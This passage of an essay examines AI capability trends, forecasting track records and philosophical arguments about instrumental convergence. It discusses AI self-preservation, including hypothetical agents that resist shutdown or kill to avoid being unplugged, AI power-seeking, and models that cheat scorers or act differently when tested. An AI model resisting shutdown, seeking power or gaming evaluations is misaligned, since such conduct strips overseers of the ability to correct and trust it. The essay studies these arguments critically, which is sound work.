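Defenders of fast growth can accept all of this, and Thorstad acknowledges that some of their models already include it. Whether growth speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly the supply of research grows. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling their capability also doubles the speed at which they do it. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes only three quarters as long. A first doubling of 12 months is followed by one of 9 months and then one of less than 7. If each doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, the 12 months become 18 and then 27. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but growth speeds up only in the first. Nobody has measured how these two rates compare for research done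 entirely by AI.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can become faster and one tenth cannot, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster. For AI, the slow part might be building chip factories or waiting for an experiment to finish. Scaling laws also account for bottlenecks, since a shortage of training text can limit a model's performance however much computing power is used to train it.

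METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, which uses its own models to develop new ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's finding that the models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks.

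That counts against the view that self-improvement will stall at once, but it does not rule out a later bottleneck. In Thorstad's process, one tenth cannot speed up. If the rest becomes twice as fast, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as fast, so the slow tenth makes little difference. If the rest becomes a hundred times as fast, the whole process becomes only 9.2 times as fast.

The finding is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In an analysis that Naam mentions in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

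Thorstad's remaining reasons concern physics and the link between computing power and intelligence. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. These limits may still lie far above human ability. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on that little power.

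Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether gains look linear depends on the units. Every 400-point difference in Elo rating multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so when a player's rating rises steadily, their odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. But he could fairly object that nobody has shown that a model with twice the horizon is twice as intelligent.

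Thorstad's best point is that a short record is weak evidence about long-term growth. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design, citing Alan Turing's role in the invention of the computer. Thorstad objects that this is one moment near the start of a field, when easy discoveries are most common. One year of faster progress at Anthropic is better evidence, but it is still a short period. Thorstad's argument therefore shows that runaway growth is not established. It gives much less reason to doubt that AI will surpass the best people at most tasks, because that would not require intelligence to multiply a thousandfold.

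### Tasks that people can set and score

METR measured its horizons mostly on programming and related tasks whose answers software can check. METR has found similar exponential trends in other areas, but with very different horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster recent progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so companies can reward correct ones during training.

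METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models may improve quickly at these tasks, but we can't predict when from the trend on programming tasks.

Agents' results on everyday work inside AI companies are also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March the company's agents completed 23 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and that by October they completed 46 percent. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about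 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are more than 30 times greater.

Part of that gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task, and someone who already knows the project may finish it several times faster. The rest is probably because real work is untidy, with unclear instructions and no exact standard for what counts as finished. So a 40-hour horizon does not mean that a company can hand any week's work to an AI, though OpenAI's figures show that the share it can hand over is growing fast.

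These methods measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. METR's reviewers look for attempts in which a model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring software, and correct the scores to reflect what the model can do. Two models with the same horizon could differ greatly in how often they try to cheat. The forecaster who expects a more capable AI to obey and the colleague who expects it to resist could both extend METR's line to a system that can do a year's work unaided. They would need a different kind of evidence to find out whether it would stop halfway through that year if someone told it to.

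## Deriving behaviour from general principles about agents

The forecaster's colleague may think that no more test records are needed. Suppose someone gives an AI a year's work and tells it to stop in June, before the work is done. If finishing is the AI's goal, the colleague argues, it has a reason to avoid stopping, however far its abilities exceed those of any model people have tested. The argument seems to need only that the AI has a goal and is good at working out how to reach it.

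In philosophy, an agent is something that acts to reach goals. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If a roboticist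 keeps trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. It also has a reason to rob banks, because the money would pay for chess tutors. It would resist being changed to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting grains of sand. But some things would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. We could then predict some of an AI's aims without knowing its final goal. Like the passenger on the way to the airport, we would not be predicting the agent's particular moves. Bostrom thinks such predictions become more useful as intelligence increases, because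 a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

Omohundro qualifies his claim about survival. Software can make exact copies of itself, so an AI that expects a copy to finish its work may have little reason to protect the original. Preserving the goal in the copy would matter more. He thinks the AI would usually still try to survive, because it could be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

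### Three chances in four

These arguments don't make clear how many goals "a wide range" includes, but we can calculate a figure for a small example. Suppose an agent can either stop now and stay in state A for good, or continue and then settle in whichever of three other states, B, C and D, it values most. Since we know nothing about its goals, we draw each state's value independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

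No state has an advantage in the draw, and the chance of a tie is zero, so each state has a 1/4 chance of getting the highest value. Stopping is best only if A gets it, so continuing is best with probability 3/4. With 99 other states instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In one example, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, which together contain three states where it can settle. One can take any four different values, without drawing them at random, and count the 24 ways of assigning them to the four states. The highest value goes to shutdown in 6 of these assignments and to another state in 18. Their theorem guaranteed only that at least half of the assignments favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this guarantee to three quarters in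 a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They add that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one assignment in a million would make it best to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this sort would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

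The theorems assume that the agent always makes the best choice, though the paper notes that this is rarely true even of programs that outperform people. Dropping the assumption changes little in the small example. An agent that makes the better choice 90 percent of the time would continue with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70 percent, instead of 75 percent.

How we divide the world into states matters much more. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose the agent can spend eternity there counting any number of sheep from 1 to 100. Stopping then leads to 100 states and continuing still leads to three, so by the same reasoning stopping is best with probability 100/103, or about 97 percent.

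If we accept that result, engineers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If we reject it because a clever agent would care very little how many sheep it counted, we can't rely on counting states. A defender of the theorem could answer that the futures open to a working AI differ much more than numbers of sheep do. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what the agent cares about, and the argument was supposed to work without such an assumption.

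### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are like a random draw, but he still finds much less convergence than Bostrom expected.

If an agent that continues lands in B, C or D by chance instead of choosing among them, continuing is worth the average of their values. This average is equally likely to be above or below A's value, so the probability that continuing is best falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Gallow proves that random desires never favour either side in a single choice between two options. Continuing had an advantage in the original example only because it led to a further choice.

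He does find a tendency to prefer options that lead to more choices later, but this is not the same as a tendency to survive. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

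This result depends on letting the agent care about how it reaches an outcome, so that surviving two rounds counts as a different outcome from surviving none and has its own value. An agent that wanted to be alive and did not care how it got there would take the safe option. Gallow's example therefore shows how much the conclusion depends on what we allow capable agents to care about, not that they will be reckless.

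Gallow agrees with Bostrom that agents will often preserve their desires. Suppose an agent will soon choose between two prizes, and could beforehand adopt new desires that would make it take the first one. If it keeps its present desires, it can take whichever prize it now prefers. With values drawn as in the small example, keeping its present desires is best two times in three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right once the goal is gone, but an agent that cares today whether a forest survives the century has a reason today to make sure it will keep protecting the forest.

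In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) partly defends the original claim. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, with much the same result as if it had been destroyed. Survival therefore offers nearly everything that destruction offers, and more. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every prospect that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more prospects.

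Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no answer as to which option gives more power. For example, if there are four possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Ruling one out | Raising one to 1/2 |
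|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The table shows the value each agent can expect. The first agent should take the first position and the second agent the second, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks prediction gets easier when an agent has a good chance of almost complete power, since that would let it bring about nearly any outcome it liked. If future AIs have to live among many rivals of similar strength, we can infer much less about them from his results.

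### Useful things that agents do not pursue

Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is not trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. The small example left out such downsides. Suppose the values lie between 0 and 1, and having to outwit the people who want to stop the agent lowers the value of continuing by 0.2. The probability that continuing is best then falls from 75 to about 55 percent, or to about 45 percent if the reduction is 0.3. People sometimes reply that these downsides would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this reply also assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

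Thorstad makes a similar point about scruples. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone who argues that AI will disempower humanity has to show that AIs will want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would do it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation-states, which seek power but do not usually obliterate all their competitors. One possible reason is that they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

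Bostrom argues that even an AI with a modest goal could keep using resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use further resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an AI that cares about nothing else never has a reason to stop. This argument applies to an agent with a single goal and no scruples. Even a slight concern for people could outweigh the small gain in certainty from a hundredth check.

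### Training does not draw goals at random

Thorstad thinks the theorems have a serious problem, because companies do not choose an AI's goals at random. He imagines meeting an old lady and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we shuffle these values, three quarters of the arrangements make one of the crimes the best option, by the same arithmetic as before. It would be silly to conclude that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Adding more possible crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous either.

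Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good goals, but answer that it may still be hard to specify ones that do not reward seeking power in harmful ways. Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligence tending to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He does not claim, however, that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random.

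Non-random goals could also be worse than random ones. If a company rewards an AI whenever it completes a task, and an interrupted task earns nothing, training may teach it to avoid interruption. If the company also rewards it for stopping on request, training may teach it the opposite. An AI whose final goal was to follow its users' current instructions would achieve that goal by stopping in June. We can learn which of these a company has produced only from evidence about trained models, not from the probability of 3/4.

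### Does a trained system have goals at all?

Gallow also asks why an AI would need desires to play chess, write emails and direct air traffic. Most machines work without them, and it isn't obvious why intelligent ones should be different.

One answer is that agents lose out by behaving inconsistently. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pence poorer. On this view, training will remove such inconsistencies until the system acts as if it were pursuing one consistent set of goals. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments like this. Bostrom makes the related point that inconsistent beliefs do an agent little harm if it never meets a clever bookmaker who can exploit them.

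A better answer is that companies want agents. Tarsney expects them to build systems that carry out complex plans by themselves, because such systems can replace human labour. An AI that works on a program for the equivalent of a week, fixing whatever gets in its way, acts as if it had a goal. But the goal may last only as long as the task, and the next user may give it a different one. Such a system might have a reason to avoid interruption during the task but no reason to gather resources for use after it.

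A system can act as if it had a goal without having Omohundro's drives. Deep Blue chose its moves as if it wanted to beat Kasparov, but it did nothing to stop IBM's engineers from switching it off. It searched only through chess positions, which did not include the computer it ran on or the possibility of being switched off. A stronger version would have played better chess but been just as easy to switch off. Omohundro's robot is different because it plans for games in the real world and represents itself as a machine. An AI agent that works on a company's computers is more like the robot, since it can find out that it is a program and which command would end it.

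### Where the concept of an agent comes from

Schopenhauer thought that analysing a concept can only reveal what people put into it. People presumably formed their concept of an agent from humans and other animals, which look for food and avoid danger, behaviour that helped their ancestors survive. If self-protection was part of the concept from the start, the claim that any agent will protect itself is a hidden analogy with animals.

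Some versions of the argument do depend on this analogy. Omohundro compares AI drives to human and animal drives, and thinks his robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". A commenter on the forum page for *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* says that people will probably build AIs with self-preserving preferences, partly "because this is roughly how humans are", and that current AIs seem a bit like that. These are reasons from experience, and we should judge them as we would any other analogy.

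Bostrom tries to avoid the analogy. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no urge to fill in tax returns, but do it because failing to would interfere with most of their other plans. The mathematical version leaves out even more of human life. Its agent is a rule for choosing the option with the highest value, with no body and no fear of death.

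This mathematics also began with people. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a sensible person deciding how much to pay to enter a gamble should consider how useful the money would be to them. But the origin of a concept doesn't affect what one can prove with it. People may have got the idea of a circle from the full moon, but theorems about circles hold for anything exactly circular. The result of 3/4 is conditional in the same way. It holds for any agent, human or not, that meets its assumptions, and no observation of a machine could refute it.

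Schopenhauer's point applies to those assumptions instead. Gallow proves that if an agent may care about anything, including which option it takes, infinitely many sets of desires make any given option the best. So knowing only that an AI has goals doesn't rule out any behaviour. An AI that lets someone switch it off could be doing what it most wants. We got a probability of 3/4 only because we spread the values evenly over four states. Thorstad similarly concludes that the argument needs substantive assumptions about how an AI learns and how it is trained.

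So the colleague has to show that the AI is planning for results it would miss by stopping, that it takes its own shutdown into account, and that it doesn't care more about following instructions than about those results. The evidence has to come from systems people can study, but the theory helps researchers decide what to look for. If a model resists shutdown in a test, researchers could repeat the test and tell the model that an identical copy will finish its work. If it stops resisting, it was probably protecting the task. If it resists as much as before, and there is reason to think it believed them, they need another explanation, such as a habit it picked up from stories about people who did not want to die.

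## How forecasts of AI capability have fared

People have been making predictions about AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Like the forecaster and her colleague, they were reasoning from machines they knew to a machine nobody had built. Their results are some evidence of how well such reasoning works, at least for questions about what AI can do.

### Always about twenty years away

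In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, which two researchers had collected by searching online. Ninety-five gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues reduced each timeline to a single year and looked for a pattern.

The predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely. Among dates before 2100, the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Predictions did not converge over time. More than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the same pattern appeared in predictions that had already failed and in those that were still open.

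Armstrong and colleagues think this fits what psychologists know about expert judgement. Experts do well at repetitive tasks when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who said in 1970 that human-level AI was twenty years away could not learn from the mistake until 1990.

They also examined some famous cases. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Several of them had designed computers or programming languages, and they were used to solving hard problems with simple models. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, pointed out that early successes kept leading to grand claims and then to disappointment. He expected this to continue, and for a long time it did. But he also concluded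 that digital computers offered no direct route to intelligent machines. Both sides were extrapolating from experience, and anyone who judged them by their credentials in 1965 would have trusted the wrong one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did better by extending exponential trends in computing. In a 1999 book, he published predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers later checked them, and 42 percent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues find this impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. But they trust Kurzweil's trends more than his judgement, since a review he commissioned of his own record gave him 102 out of 108.

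By the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth conference, many researchers had become very cautious. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll of people who attended the anniversary event. Of the 123 who answered, 50 thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 thought they never would.

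### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to score because people disagree about what would count. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose participants disagreed so widely about extinction, also asked questions with clear answers. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with exceptionally good records on geopolitical questions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions, four of which concerned AI benchmarks. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on those four.

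| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would be surprised by all of them. The superforecasters may therefore have made one large mistake instead of four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' figures at about 1 in 500. The superforecasters were not pessimistic about all technology, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

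Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and energy, individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. The institute warns that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow changes, which suits such rules. So the result does not show that extending a trend would have predicted the gold medal.

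### Most people expected slower progress

In 2025 the institute started surveying a larger panel, with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them to forecast METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability, which was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

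Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews eighteen months of forecasts, including his own as a panel member. He had expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers software can check. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

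A group of enthusiasts did well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people, half of whom expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. They made these forecasts around the start of 2025:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Programming (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
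| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters had some advantages over those in the 2022 tournament. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had assumed it would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold.

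### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how companies might build a superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were later. These claims are compatible because a year can be more likely than any other even if there is a 70 percent chance that the event will come after it.

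Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, later compared it with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario took about eighteen months. By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75 percent, or sixteen months. They were grading their own forecasts, but they had published exact numbers in advance, so others could check the results. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. Todd notes that its leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

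These grades cover only the early part of the scenario. Its most dramatic claim, that AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within about a year, cannot yet be checked. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, that transition would happen sometime between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The forecasters have also revised their dates since publication. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moves Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that METR's measurements suggested time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he now thought such an AI would need a time horizon of one year instead of three. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.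 Even a forecast built on a trend can therefore depend heavily on someone's judgement of what time horizon the AI would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this a huge weakness, and the forecasters have started to use other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Trends, judgement and base rates

People who extended recent trends have mostly done better than people who relied on judgement or on how often similar things had happened before. Forecasting by AI is an example. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, writes that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future, reverses its author's 2025 judgement that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval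 Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters still finished ahead of a team of AI programs, but by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. A year earlier the gap was 20 points.

But forecasting from trends requires choosing which trend to extend. In early 2025 Todd did not know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one, and his forecasts underestimated progress. He also says he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

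Base rates were a particularly poor guide in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. OpenAI's AI solved one in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

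In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes forecasting a similar question about the Millennium Prize Problems. The problems had been around for roughly a century on average, and mathematicians had solved only one, so the base rate was very low. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from a solution. Mayland gave that statement more weight than anything else and put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 40 percent, twice the panel's median. A different company produced the first AI solution only a few months later than Hassabis had suggested. The panel's question is still officially open because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before recognizing it.

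Following a trend would not have been enough here either. FrontierMath scores were rising quickly, but Todd gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, and he could not work out the size of that gap from test scores.

Armstrong and colleagues had drawn a similar distinction in 2014. They thought people could predict progress that takes only hard work and resources, but not progress that needs insight, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. They were right that nobody could say when someone would prove it. But companies built an AI that could prove it, partly by spending more on the sort of training that already worked, so the two kinds of progress were less separate than they looked.

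Forecasters who extrapolate from trends have also been lucky in their timing. Progress has kept up its pace or accelerated since 2024, which favours anyone who assumes that rapid progress will continue. If it slows down, their forecasts will be wrong, and forecasts that now seem too cautious will look better.

### From under 1 percent to 70 in eight months

Forecasters sometimes have no trend to extend. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out by trying things. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. Those scores alone were consistent with almost any forecast of later progress.

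In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The difference of almost 30 points came from the software around the model, so a forecast of the ARC-AGI-3 score could be right or badly wrong depending on which version the forecaster meant.

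Forecasters would have done better to use earlier tests as a reference class than to extend a trend. On the previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent eighteen months later. Someone who knew that AI often masters a leading test within about two years of its release would have expected a rapid rise on the new one. But this record does not justify expecting the same for every human ability, because people can only make tests of this kind for tasks with a definite answer.

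### Open-ended work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks without such an answer. In Hong's tests of November 2026, the tasks came from the staff's own work and people graded the results by hand. All six models fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, though two of Anthropic's models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They had trouble identifying the most important findings, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 65 percent of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 percent, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A forecaster who predicted both index scores perfectly could therefore still have been surprised by how much more useful one model was.

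Tests from a single month cannot show whether models are improving at this work as fast as they are on benchmarks. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as quickly as optimists predict but useful only as quickly as sceptics predict. The revenue figures are evidence against this view, since customers presumably pay for models because they find them useful. But they may be paying mainly for help with programming, in which case the revenue is weak evidence that models are useful for research or management.

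### Patel, Erdil and the panel

Patel has since shortened his forecast. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. His argument is partly an analogy, and its strength depends on whether other fields share the features that made progress in mathematics so fast. AI research shares some of them, because researchers can often measure whether a change has improved a model. It is less clear how to measure good judgement in diplomacy.

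The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, he gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will improve so explosively that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Epoch AI says he expects benchmark scores to rise quickly but thinks they are less informative about how close AI is to replacing human workers. New benchmark records therefore give him less reason than Patel to change his mind.

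The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is even more cautious. Its median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Employers and laws may take time to change after a machine can do a job, but 69 years is a long time for that to take. The second date had also moved 48 years earlier since the previous survey, so the estimates cannot have been very firm.

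In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as people who expected it later, so we can't use their accuracy so far to decide whom to believe. Both groups predicted the next year's test scores reasonably well but disagreed about what would follow from them.

### What nobody has scored

The same problem affects forecasts of risk. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts gave it 9 percent.

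Skill at one kind of question may not extend to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A conditional question asks what will happen if something else happens first. The forecaster and her colleague are arguing about one such question, whether an AI will obey if it becomes far more capable than people.

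All the forecasts scored so far also concern systems that people could still evaluate. We can still evaluate some abilities that surpass our own. If an AI predicted elections better than anyone alive, we could wait for the results and count its mistakes. But Epoch AI's staff had to judge the models' research by reading it. If a future model's research were far better than their own, they might not be able to tell it from research that only looked better. They then might not be able to score a forecast that the model would do excellent work, even after the work was finished.

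## Whether the behaviour of weaker models predicts that of stronger ones

A model that passes a test of ability, such as proving a hard theorem, has that ability unless it cheated. But a model can pass a test of good behaviour and still behave badly elsewhere. If it stops when someone tells it to during a test, it may be following instructions, or it may have noticed that it is being tested.

Companies always want more capable models, but the behaviour they reward can change from one model to the next, so trends in capability have steadier pressure behind them. Within a single training run, capability can be regular enough to predict in detail. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* describes experiments on 13 models, in which researchers used a short early stretch of reinforcement learning to extrapolate the final change in a model's parameters.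 This made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96 percent of the model's reasoning performance, but it can't be used to predict whether the finished model will keep its promises.

### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists have a similar problem. They cannot feed people a chemical to see whether it causes cancer, so they feed it to rats. The result is a good guide only if rats resemble people in whatever makes the chemical cause cancer. But to know that, toxicologists would seemingly have to know already what the chemical does to people, and then they would not need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Some critics think animal research never solves this problem. In *Are animal models predictive for humans?* (2009), Shanks, Greek and Greek conclude that animal models fall far short of predicting how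 people respond to drugs and other chemicals.

One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, objects that extrapolation would then be easiest to justify when we know least, because someone who knows little about two animals will know of few differences between them. A forecaster would make this mistake if she expected stronger models to obey only because she knew of no reason why they might not.

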